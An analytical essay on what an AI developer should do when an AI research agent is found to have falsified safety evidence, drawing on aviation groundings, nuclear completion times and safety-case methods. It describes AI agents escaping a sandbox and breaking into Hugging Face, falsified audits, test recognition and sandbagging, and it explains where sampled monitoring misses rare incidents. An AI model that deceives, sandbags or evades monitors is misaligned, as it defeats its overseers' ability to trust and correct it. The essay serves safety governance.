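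On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX the next day. By 12 March, regulators in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had done the same. They had no flight recorder data, but they considered the crashes of two nearly new aircraft of the same model within five months sufficient reason to ground it.

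The FAA wanted evidence that the MAX was unsafe before grounding it, whereas foreign regulators had asked whether anyone could still vouch for the aircraft. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA announced that its review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and that no other authority had supplied data that would justify doing so. The next morning, Canada grounded the MAX, and Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had followed similar paths. Boeing also showed them that a part recovered from the wreckage indicated the wing flaps had been retracted, the position in which MCAS could activate. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 p.m. that day.

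The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX ended in November 2020, after 20 months. Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA (2020) required new flight-control software, new display software, changes to the wiring that controls the tail, revised crew procedures, a test of the sensor system and an operational readiness flight. These requirements were much more extensive than the one-hour manual revision of two years earlier.

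Boeing's behaviour during the grounding gives some support to the argument about incentives. In January 2019, with the MAX still in service, the company proposed that pilots learn about MCAS from written material. A year later, with the fleet grounded, it recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot. The second crash must have influenced that recommendation too, so the grounding can't be the only cause.

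However, the halt didn't make the repair quick. In November 2018 a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots to expect the fix in "maybe six weeks-ish". In January 2020 the flight-control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the updated software. If the MAX had still been flying, Boeing and the FAA would have been under pressure to install the fix before finding its faults. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to replace a tainted audit with a hurried one and redeploy the model on the basis of it.

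### The DC-10 and the MD-11

In two other cases, the FAA acted before investigators had established the cause. In the first, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing during take-off from Chicago on 25 May 1979, and 273 people died. The FAA began with inspections, and when these turned up more damaged pylons, it suspended the type certificate, its approval of the design, on 6 June. It restored the certificate 37 days later, on 13 July, under a new inspection regime. By then investigators suspected a maintenance shortcut in which mechanics removed the engine and pylon as one piece, but they did not issue their official finding on the cause until December.

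This is the closest aviation parallel to a suspended safety case. The FAA withdrew an approval because it no longer trusted the basis for it, without first concluding that the design was defective. It then investigated and reinstated the approval.

In a similar accident on 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11, a cargo aircraft of a type that succeeded the DC-10, lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. It crashed, killing its three crew and people on the ground. Three days later, UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s on Boeing's recommendation. On 8 November the FAA barred the type from flying until operators had inspected the aircraft and corrected any faults by a method it approved, while acknowledging that the cause was still under investigation. A week later it extended the ban to the remaining DC-10s because of their similar design. Later that month, investigators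 reported fatigue cracks in the engine mounting. By January 2026 UPS had retired its MD-11s, while FedEx planned to return its own to service.

| Aircraft | What regulators knew when they halted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **DC-10, 1979** | A pylon had failed and others were damaged. Nobody had formally established why. | The FAA restored the certificate after 37 days. |
| **737 MAX, 2019** | Foreign regulators knew of two similar crashes. The FAA had understood the role of MCAS since November 2018, but waited for evidence that linked the second crash to the first. | The aircraft returned after 20 months with new software and wiring. |
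| **MD-11, 2025** | An engine and pylon had come off. The cause was still under investigation. | UPS retired its fleet. FedEx planned to return its aircraft to service. |

Of the three aircraft, the FAA was slowest to ground the 737 MAX, which it understood best. It knew enough about MCAS to write a procedure for pilots, which made continued flight seem reasonable. With the DC-10 and the MD-11, nobody could tell crews how to cope with an engine that might fall off for unknown reasons.

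A developer with a tainted audit does not know what the audit missed, so it cannot design a safeguard for that particular fault. It can only add general restrictions and hope that they cover it.

### Halting before anyone is hurt

All three groundings followed fatal crashes. An AI safety case might be suspended before the model has harmed anyone, and the model might be as safe as the tainted evidence suggested. A crash is direct evidence that something is wrong with an aircraft, while a falsified audit shows that something is wrong with the auditor. The company then knows as much about the model's safety as it would have if nobody had done the audit.

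Hindsight also makes the MAX look like a stronger precedent than it is. One disaster under an interim measure does not show that such measures usually fail. The FAA issues hundreds of directives a year, and many let aircraft keep flying while airlines carry out a repair. Most of those decisions end without an accident, so no congressional committee reports on them.

An advocate of halting can reply that regulators sometimes act before anyone dies. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery failures that had killed nobody. AI developers may also be unable to rely on learning from accidents as aviation does. A crash is limited to one aircraft and the people near it, and it leaves wreckage and recordings for investigators to study. If the first serious failure of a frontier model could be irreversible, halting only after it happened would be too late.

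That reply depends on the claim about severity. It is persuasive when a model could help with mass-casualty weapons or evade its developer's control, and the lost evidence was the main reason to believe it wouldn't. The groundings offer little support for halting a weaker model, or one whose lost test made little difference to the safety case. They show that a regulator can reasonably stop a system before knowing why it failed, but not that losing evidence should always count as a failure.

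### Whether staff would still report problems

An automatic halt could also make tainted evidence harder to find. An engineer who notices that an AI researcher has fabricated a result would know that reporting it would stop the training run, delay colleagues' work and perhaps cost the company a lot of money. She might wait until she is certain or describe the problem as a formatting error, and her manager might decide that the result was never part of the safety case.

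A rule that attaches a large, automatic penalty to a safety finding gives people a reason not to make the finding, as Boeing's history shows. In 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the 737 MAX and the previous model interchangeably. This made a finding that pilots needed extensive retraining very expensive, and Boeing staff worked to avoid it. According to the House Transportation Committee, the aim of avoiding simulator training limited some of the aircraft's safety features, and the 737's chief technical pilot boasted of the money he had saved by talking airlines out of the training.

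Boeing also kept quiet when no such penalty applied. It knew from August 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and told neither the FAA nor its customers about the fault until after the Lion Air crash. Dropping the automatic halt would therefore not guarantee honest reporting. A discretionary rule can also discourage reports, because staff who expect managers to keep the system running anyway have little reason to risk their careers by speaking up.

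A developer can make reporting less disruptive by keeping the first halt brief. OpenAI already has a 30-minute rule for security alerts. Under a similar rule for evidence, a developer could pause only the work that depended on the doubtful source, and extend the pause if a first check failed to clear it. Staff would then risk losing hours of work with most reports and months with only a few.

The company can also protect people who report problems, and it can punish concealment more severely than the original fault. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976 so that pilots and mechanics do not have to confess directly to the FAA. The company can also assign the checking to people who lose nothing from a halt, such as outside auditors with access to records that the training team cannot alter.

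Checkers outside the training team matter most, because if the only people who can see the tainted evidence are those whose training run it would stop, a strict rule might lead to fewer reports and more undetected fraud than a lenient one.

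## The case for continuing under fallback safeguards

Staff would have less to fear from reporting a discredited source if the company could keep the model running under fallback safeguards for a limited time.

People who favour this answer accept that the company has lost assurance, but argue that it can compensate by making a narrower safety claim. In the invented example, the red-teaming alone was too weak to show that the model is safe for every customer, with all its tools, indefinitely. It might still be enough to show that the model is safe for two weeks when used by a few hundred vetted customers, with no ability to browse the internet or run code. The company bears the burden of proof for this new, narrower safety case, as it did for the first.

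For the smaller case to hold, the substitute safeguard has to reduce the particular risk that the lost evidence was about. Cutting off a model's internet access helps a lot if the risk is that it might attack other companies' systems, but very little if the risk is that it might explain how to make a nerve agent. The substitute also has to be independent of the discredited source, or the company has replaced one doubtful support with another. Finally, it has to expire, or the company would lose its incentive to finish the revalidation.

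### Running a reactor with a broken generator

Every US power reactor runs under technical specifications, which are part of its licence. For each important safety system, they set a limiting condition for operation, which is the minimum equipment that must work while the reactor is running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in a letter to plant owners that these conditions generally require every redundant safety component to work, so that a plant could lose any one of them and still cope with an accident. When a component fails, the plant may run without it for a fixed period, called the completion time, but must then move to a safe condition if the component still doesn't work.

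Emergency diesel generators show how this works. A reactor core needs cooling even after shutdown, and the pumps need electricity. The grid normally supplies it, and diesel generators take over if the grid fails. In a standard text from the NRC (2001), each of a plant's two safety circuits has its own generator, which starts automatically when the voltage drops. Suppose a routine test shows that one of the two will not start. The reactor is in no immediate danger, but if the grid failed it would now depend on a single machine. A specification that the NRC holds for one plant sets these limits:

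1. Within 24 hours, staff must either establish that the other generator does not have the same fault or test it.
2. Within seven days, they must get the failed generator working again.
3. Whatever else fails in the meantime, they have at most 14 days from the moment the plant first fell short of the limiting condition.

If staff miss the deadline, they must shut the reactor down. Under the NRC's standard text (2001), they have six hours after that to reach hot standby if a containment seal is leaking, and 36 hours to reach cold shutdown. In hot standby, the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot. The same limits normally apply to generators. This gives operators time to bring the plant down from full power in an orderly way without straining its systems.

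Completion times depend on what has failed and why. The limit for the containment seal is one hour. Some plants allow 72 hours for a generator, but only 12 if a line from the grid is also out of service. The plant with the seven-day limit was temporarily allowed 14 days if a generator was unavailable only because staff were cleaning its fuel storage tank, provided that the smaller tank beside the generator stayed full enough. A company that does not know why its AI researcher falsified results has no such harmless explanation, so by this logic its deadline should be short.

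The NRC and the plant agree on all of this before anything breaks. If the seven days run out, the reactor shuts down, even if the repair is nearly finished and the plant has electricity to sell. Nobody has to argue at that point that the reactor has become dangerous. The 14-day limit also closes the loophole of running for months on a series of overlapping failures, each within its own deadline. An AI developer could exploit the same loophole by starting a new interim period every time it found another falsified result.

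One large difference between the two situations is that an operator with a dead generator knows what has failed and has good reason to trust the rest of the plant, whereas a company with a tainted audit does not know whether anything is wrong with the model. Nuclear plants use a separate process, the operability determination, for equipment whose condition is merely in doubt. The deadline carries over to AI easily enough, but deciding how long it should be is harder.

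### How long a risk budget lasts

Engineers set the original completion times largely by judgement, but the NRC has since let plants calculate some of them. The NRC's *License Amendment Request for Adoption of TSTF-505, Revision 1*, a model application for plants to copy, includes the option to calculate a longer, "risk-informed" completion time. The calculation starts from the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would damage the reactor core. Each plant estimates this frequency with a computer model that combines the failure rates of its components with the ways those failures could lead to an accident.

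Call the frequency with everything working *f₀*, and the frequency with the generator out of service *f₁*. The broken generator then adds *f₁ − f₀* to the risk per year. According to EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026), training material from the US electricity industry's research institute, the added probability of core damage is this difference multiplied by the time the generator stays broken. If the plant may add no more than a fixed amount of probability, its risk budget *B*, then the longest time *T* it can run is:

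*T = B ÷ (f₁ − f₀)*

Suppose the frequency rises from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10,000 a year, and the budget for added risk is 1 in a million. The added risk is 9 in 100,000 a year, so the budget lasts 0.000001 / 0.00009 = 0.011 years, or about four days.

The budget runs down faster if something else breaks. Suppose a second failure after two days raises the frequency to 1 in 1,000 a year. By then the plant has used about half its budget, and at the new rate the other half lasts about four and a half hours.

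In practice the industry's guidance is looser than this example. It requires a plant to take extra precautions once the added probability reaches 1 in a million, and sets the limit on the calculated time at ten times that. In the example this would allow about 40 days, but the guidance caps the time at 30 days whatever the formula gives. The cap is sensible because the calculated time is only as reliable as the plant's risk model. Regulators have also had doubts about the method. In November 2016 the NRC suspended its approval of the first version of the programme, and the industry group behind it submitted a revised version after a series of meetings. A May 2026 procedure (NRC, 2026) sets aside 75 to 125 hours at a site with two reactors for checking how the plant assesses and manages risk during maintenance, including its use of calculated completion times.

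No AI developer can yet put credible numbers into this formula. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and these parts change little from year to year. A frontier model is a few months old, and its successor may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

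Testing can't replace observing a model in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company can't put a model in every situation it might meet, so it relies on proxies, meaning tests and observations in more limited settings. The model may also realise that it is being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The discrepancy was reassuring in this case, but it means that a developer can't infer the real rate from test results. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for bad behaviour, but RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* points out that what these agents find depends on their methods, access and resources, and doesn't show how often the problem arises in real use.

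Buhl and colleagues' sketch gives a target of at most one mass-casualty event in ten million years, but the formula requires estimates of the actual risk with and without the lost safeguard. In the invented example, much of the evidence for these estimates would come from the discredited AI researcher.

The formula is still useful in reverse. To run its model for two weeks within a risk budget of 1 in a million, a company has to believe that doing so adds risk at a rate of no more than about 1 in 38,000 a year. If nobody there would defend that figure to a reviewer, the company should choose a shorter period, tighter restrictions or a halt. It can also set the deadline in advance by judgement, as nuclear engineers did before they had risk models.

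### Aircraft that fly with faults

Airlines make similar decisions every day without any calculation. A minimum equipment list sets out which items on an aircraft may be broken when it takes off, what the crew or mechanics must do to compensate, and how soon the airline must repair them. Regulators approve a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline draws up its own list, which may be stricter. In the United States, airlines must repair Category B items within three days, Category C items within ten and Category D items within 120, not counting the day the fault is recorded. Each Category A item has its own limit. Any item that affects the aircraft's safety and is not on the list must be working.

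When equipment on an aircraft fails, the restriction on flying usually matches the lost function. An airline can typically fly a plane with a broken weather radar if forecasters expect no storms along the route. Whether the restriction matches the loss is also a good test of fallback safeguards for AI, but it only works when someone knows which risk the missing evidence addressed.

The Boeing 787 is a guide to what to do when an important part of the argument for a system's safety fails. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston, and nine days later smoke from a battery forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the 787 in the United States, and other regulators followed. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but both incidents happened before the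 fleet had flown 100,000. Boeing had also concluded from its tests that a short circuit in one battery cell would not spread to the others, but it did spread in the Boston fire.

In April 2013 the FAA approved a modification that let the Boeing 787 return to service, although nobody had established what started the short circuits. Boeing put more insulation between the battery cells, changed the charging system, and enclosed the battery in a steel box vented outside the aircraft. The US investigators' final report, in late 2014, still did not conclusively identify the cause of the short circuit in Boston. In January 2014, before that report came out, a cell overheated in another Japan Airlines 787 on the ground in Tokyo, and the damage stayed inside the box.

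The 787's steel box contains a battery fire whatever its cause, and Boeing could test it by setting a battery on fire. The interim procedure for 737 MAX crews relied on the same assumption about pilots as the original design. The 787 example partly answers the objection that a developer can't design safeguards against a fault it hasn't identified, because a developer can sometimes contain the consequences without knowing the cause. It supports only a modest version of the argument, however, because the aircraft spent about three months on the ground before the FAA accepted the fallback. AI models can also search for gaps in their containment, which a fire can't do, and the models in the Hugging Face incident found one.

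Airbus used a different kind of fallback in 2025, after a JetBlue A320 pitched down on 30 October without any command from the pilots. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls (Airbus, 2025). The same day, the European aviation regulator, EASA, issued an emergency directive because a software update had made one of the onboard computers susceptible to this corruption (EASA, 2026). The recall affected around 6,000 aircraft (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025).

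Airlines fixed many of the affected A320s by reinstalling the previous version of the software, which took two or three hours per aircraft, as The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* reported. EASA's directive required airlines to replace or modify the affected computer before the next flight, but it did not require them to use the old software, as a contributor to a system-safety mailing list noted in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*. EASA later replaced the directive with one that offers other ways to comply.

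Airlines could reinstall the old software with some confidence because it had been used in flight for years and lacked the change that caused the problem. The aircraft were grounded only while the work was done, which is about as little disruption as a fallback can cause. AI developers usually keep their older models, so they can sometimes revert to one in the same way.

### Restricting an AI model

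If the company in the example went back to last year's model, customers would lose some capability but keep the service. The older model would have a longer record in use and might have its own safety case that is still valid. The company would have to check, since that safety case may also rest on the AI researcher's work. The older model may lack protections that the company added later, such as those against new ways of tricking it into giving dangerous answers.

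Removing tools or internet access limits what the model can do by itself. It can no longer send data to a stranger's server or change a customer's files, though it can still write faulty code that a customer then runs. OpenAI restricted its Astra model in a similar way in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The restrictions included isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, and extra monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements and let the rest continue.

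A company can also restrict who can use the model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI*, an Italian news report, describes a plan to give vetted cyber defence professionals access that others do not get. It also lists measures for suspicious requests, such as blocking the response, passing the request to a safer model or referring it to a specialist team. Vetting keeps out people who want to misuse the model, but it does much less to protect honest customers from a model that deceives or sabotages its users, which was the subject of the tainted audit.

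Human review can help with both kinds of risk, but people can't read everything. Suppose reviewers check a random 1% of outputs and always recognise a bad one. If the model produces a single dangerous output, they have a 1% chance of seeing it. If it produces 100, they have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults, but it can't be relied on to stop a rare, severe one. A person would need to approve each consequential action, such as a change to a customer's database, before the system takes it, which is practical only if there are few such actions.

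Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, allowed interim measures when a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could introduce immediately. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy could approve measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker or simpler to put in place. For deployment, Anthropic's examples included blocking some responses, switching to a less capable model in a particular domain, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. For security, Anthropic suggested moving the model's weights to an isolated network that served no other purpose. The two officials had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors.

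Anthropic's rule was stricter in one respect than the nuclear rules, which accept a smaller safety margin for a few days. It required interim measures to provide the same assurance as the full safeguards. But it set no fixed deadline, so the measures could continue until the permanent safeguards were ready. It also did not require the measures to be independent of whatever had gone wrong, presumably because Anthropic wrote it for cases where safeguards were late, not for cases where the safety evidence turned out to be false.

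### OpenAI's layers of protection

A developer with several working protections can tighten some of them when it loses confidence in another. In November 2026 OpenAI described four layers: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions or outputs, and monitoring. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, using network barriers that cut off the whole cluster. Sandboxes limit what a model has permission to do, and virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers.

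Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for everyday work, the restrictions it had during training no longer apply. Staff can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If OpenAI then lost its evidence about the model's alignment, one possible fallback would be to restore those restrictions. The sandbox would already exist, so OpenAI would not have to build one in a hurry, but the model would lose the access to Slack and code that made it useful to staff.

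The monitoring itself has several layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the reasoning and tool use the classifiers flag, plus a random 5% of what they pass. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened, writing and running code if needed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) adds another stage of automated investigation, followed by a human response. Frontier RL runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the classifiers and go straight to the AI reviewer.

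The 5% sample has the same weakness as human sampling. If the classifiers miss an incident, the reviewer has a 1 in 20 chance of seeing it. The classifiers would have to miss 14 separate incidents before the reviewer had an even chance of seeing at least one.

When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, its monitoring system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

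The September alert is stronger evidence than the replay, because nobody had scripted the incident. The replay was an easier test because OpenAI built the expanded monitoring after the Hugging Face incident and knew what the agents had done. In both cases the agents had already left their confinement by the time anyone knew, so monitoring is an adequate fallback only for harms that take longer to occur than the response takes.

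### When the fallback has the same source

The most serious objection to fallback safeguards is that they are suspect too if the AI system whose safety case is suspended, or a closely related model, built, tested or runs them. In OpenAI's system, the reviewer and the investigator are AI models. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models test its sandboxes by trying to escape from them, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* predicts that models will soon do most of the company's security work.

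Nuclear operators face a version of this problem when a generator fails. They have 24 hours to rule out a common cause or test the second generator, because two machines with the same make, mechanics and fuel may well have the same fault. Until they do, they can't be sure they have a backup. The company in the example could run the same check on each of its possible fallbacks.

| Fallback | How the AI researcher could have tainted it | How the company could check |
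|---|---|---|
| **A more sensitive monitor** | It wrote the tests that showed how much the monitor catches. | People write new tests and measure the catch rate again. |
| **Last year's model** | It may have audited that model too. | Staff look up who produced the evidence in the old safety case. |
| **No tools or internet access** | It may have written some of the code that enforces the restriction. | Engineers inspect the code and try to reach the internet from inside. |
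| **Human approval of actions** | It may write the summaries that reviewers read. | Reviewers work from the original logs. |

The monitor is the weakest safeguard. Making it more sensitive produces more alerts, but if the AI researcher's tests concealed a whole class of behaviour that the monitor misses, no setting will reveal it. New tests would help. If people plant 300 violations of their own and the monitor catches all of them, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. The company learns much less about kinds of violations that nobody thought to plant.

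Deciding what counts as a close relative is harder. If the AI researcher falsified results because its training rewarded impressive findings, another model with the same training may do so too, even if the two have never interacted. Bowkis and colleagues' point about similar agents making similar errors also applies here. A monitor from another developer, or a much older model, would be more independent but might be too weak to interpret a stronger model's actions, so the company may have to choose between a monitor it can trust and a more capable one.

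Defenders of fallbacks can fairly reply that AI agents now contribute to so much of a developer's software that a rule against anything they have touched would leave no fallbacks. A company can often check software without trusting whoever made it. If an untrusted model escapes from a sandbox during a test, engineers can confirm for themselves that the hole is real. Only its failures to escape are suspect, because it might not have tried. OpenAI can therefore keep using its models to look for weaknesses, as long as it doesn't treat their failure to find any as proof that there are none.

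Outside experts could do some of this checking. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations would assess its safety work from within. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest RL run, and Apollo Research will assess whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are the right subjects for judging fallback safeguards, and the assessors do not depend on the AI system whose work they are checking.

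The assessors' access may be too narrow for the purpose. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Conversations with employees would matter a great deal to someone trying to find out which safeguards a discredited agent had worked on, because the engineers who used the agent may be the only people who remember.

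The objection therefore rules out only some fallbacks. It is weakest against simple ones, such as cutting off access, bringing back an old model whose safety evidence people produced, or having a person approve each action. But these also remove most of what makes a frontier model useful. A company whose chatbot answers customers' questions might barely notice the loss, while the same restrictions could nearly halt an agent that writes and runs code all day.

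## The case for continuing on the evidence that survives

A company that can't adopt the fallbacks it trusts could instead try to show that it doesn't need them. It would keep the model running as before and rely on evidence that doesn't depend on the discredited source.

Engineers who write a good safety case expect some of their evidence to turn out wrong, so they base the conclusion on several lines of evidence. When one fails, the others may still be enough to establish the conclusion. Defenders of continuing ask whether the remaining evidence meets the standard that the company applied at launch. Advocates of halting can accept that test, but the two sides disagree about how often a damaged safety case will pass it.

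Defenders can also argue that stopping the model whenever any piece of evidence failed would discourage extra testing. Each added test could later interrupt the service, so the safety case with the least evidence would be the easiest to maintain. If a developer could keep operating when the remaining evidence was sufficient, it would have a reason to gather more than the minimum.

### Tracing what depended on the source

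To find out how much of its safety case survives, the company lists the people, AI systems and tools involved in each item of evidence. It marks the tainted items and traces each one to the claims that rely on it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) advises developers to package evidence with a description of its provenance, methods and tools. A company that had done so would already have most of the list.

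The company should trace the doubts it dismissed as well as the claims it accepted. Suppose an engineer worried that the model could recognise tests, and her colleagues dropped the matter because the AI researcher had checked and found no sign of it. That worry is open again, although it may not appear in the finished argument.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method of the same name for building and challenging safety cases. The method has explicit rules for doubts about a safety case, which it calls defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason a claim might be false, an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning that leads to the claim, and an undermining defeater is a reason the evidence might be unreliable. The discovery that an AI system doing research falsified results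 is an undermining defeater for all the evidence it handled.

Under the rules that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, a reviewer attaches the defeater to the suspect item. The claim that rests on that item becomes "unsupported", as does every higher claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion. These claims may still be true, because a failed argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. The company then investigates. If it refutes the defeater, the claims regain their support. If it confirms the defeater, it must change the argument or the system, unless it judges the flaw insignificant and openly accepts it as a residual doubt.

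A safety case's conclusion loses its support as soon as someone raises a credible doubt, before anyone has investigated. A company that wants to keep operating the system has to build a new argument from the surviving evidence. If the doubt is about an audit, for example, the company can't just delete the audit from the old argument, because the step it supported no longer follows unless the audit was redundant.

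Removing the audit from the safety case could even make the case look stronger. A simple way to calculate confidence in a conclusion is to multiply together the confidence in each part. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a fragment of an argument about cyber misuse. To be 95% confident in a conclusion with seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each one. Removing one component would raise the product to nearly 96%, although the developer would know less than before. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this problem and in August 2025 stopped recommending the calculation for general use.

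### Spare supports and separate ones

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives formulas for confidence in a claim that depend on why the claim has more than one support. Sometimes the supports address the same worry by different methods. In the paper's example, testing makes a developer 95% confident that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, makes the developer 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. A developer who then had to discard the static analysis would drop from 99.5% confidence to 95%, which might still be acceptable. If one method caught only problems that the other also caught, using both would give no more confidence than using the stronger one alone.

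In other arguments, each piece of evidence covers a different hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine one hazard that accounts for 60% of the risk, with 90% confidence in the evidence on it; a second that accounts for 30%, with 95% confidence; and a remainder of 10%, with 80% confidence. The weighted total is 90.5%. If the developer lost the evidence on the second hazard and counted its confidence there as zero, the total would fall to 62%, because the other evidence doesn't cover that hazard.

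The company in the invented example therefore needs to know whether its red team tested for deception as well as misuse. If it did, its findings partly replace the audit. If the team left deception to the AI researcher to avoid duplicating work, its findings do almost nothing to fill the gap, even though the red-teaming was honest and thorough.

Assurance 2.0 may also set a standard that no AI developer can meet. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote it mainly for systems such as flight controls, and it requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. It also requires a safety case so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision, so a case that a falsified audit can overturn never met the standard.

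### The review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies Assurance 2.0 to a real AI safety case, and several of its criticisms affect how much of the case would survive a loss of evidence. DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. It said a model would need two abilities to do so: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what it is and how people are using it. Since lacking either ability would make the model safe, DeepMind could apparently fall back on its awareness tests if it had to discard its stealth tests.

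The reviewers rejected that structure because a model with stealth but no situational awareness might find the facts it needed in its instructions, and a model with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities. Losing either set of tests would then leave the conclusion unsupported.

The reviewers also found that the number of tests overstated the evidence. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to notice the same thing, that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. They counted about three distinct tests. Losing one of the nine would therefore remove very little evidence, but losing either of the other two would remove about a third of the distinct evidence. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers thought only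 two gave meaningful support and two others were weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

The model might also have underperformed on purpose in both sets of tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging that DeepMind had listed as a limitation. If this were confirmed, the stealth and awareness results would both be less reliable, even though they came from different tasks. Tracing who ran each test would not reveal this kind of dependence between the results, because it comes from the model.

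The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about how the model performed on these tasks and only weakly supported the broader claims that matter for deployment. They also said that a developer can't accept the remaining risks of a safety case while the case has unmitigated defeaters. Under that rule, a company with an open question about its audit could not approve continued operation until it had answered the question or shown that the answer made no difference.

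The review was a hard test of a document that DeepMind may have intended only as research, and the reviewers praised the document for being unusually explicit. The review took about four person-months of work over three months. A developer's own staff could move faster with full access to the records, but a company that promises to check which evidence survives "before deciding" may end up running the model for weeks without an answer.

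### The invented example in numbers

Suppose that before any testing the company put the odds that the model was safe at 1 to 1, and that each of the three supports favours safety by ten to one. For each one, the company would be ten times as likely to see such a good result from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use the logarithm of this ratio as one measure of how strongly evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite.

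If the supports are independent, the company can multiply the ratios:

*1 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 to 1 in favour of safety*

The chance that the model is unsafe is then 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. This is well below the company's limit of 1%, so the company launches the model. The table shows this chance when the safety case loses supporting evidence, first as if nobody had gathered the tainted evidence, and then taking the fraud itself into account.

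| Supports left | Odds of safety | Chance the model is unsafe | Chance if such a fraud is twice as likely with an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three** | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | No fraud discovered |
| **Two** | 100 to 1 | 0.99% | 2.0% |
| **One** | 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 16.7% |

The safety case has lost two supports, because the AI researcher supplied both the audit and the tests of the monitor. The chance that the model is unsafe is about nine times the limit. If three supports had come from three different sources, the case would have lost only one and would still just pass, at least on the simple calculation.

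The last column also counts the discovery of deliberate falsification as evidence against the model's safety. Leaving this out is too generous, because an AI researcher that hides bad results has more to hide when the model is unsafe. Suppose it would falsify the audit of an unsafe model 20% of the time and the audit of a safe one 10% of the time. Catching it then halves the odds of safety, from 100:1 to 50:1, and a case that had lost only one piece of supporting evidence now fails. Its margin was so small that it would fail even if falsification were only 2% more likely with an unsafe model.

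The size of the correction should depend on why the AI researcher lied. If it invented results to avoid tedious work, it would have done so whether or not the model was safe, so no correction is needed. If it shares its training with the model, the model may be dishonest too, and the correction should be larger. Staff caught it in a different project, so they should correct by less than if they had caught it falsifying this audit. If the audit's transcripts survive in logs that the AI researcher couldn't alter, people can also score them again.

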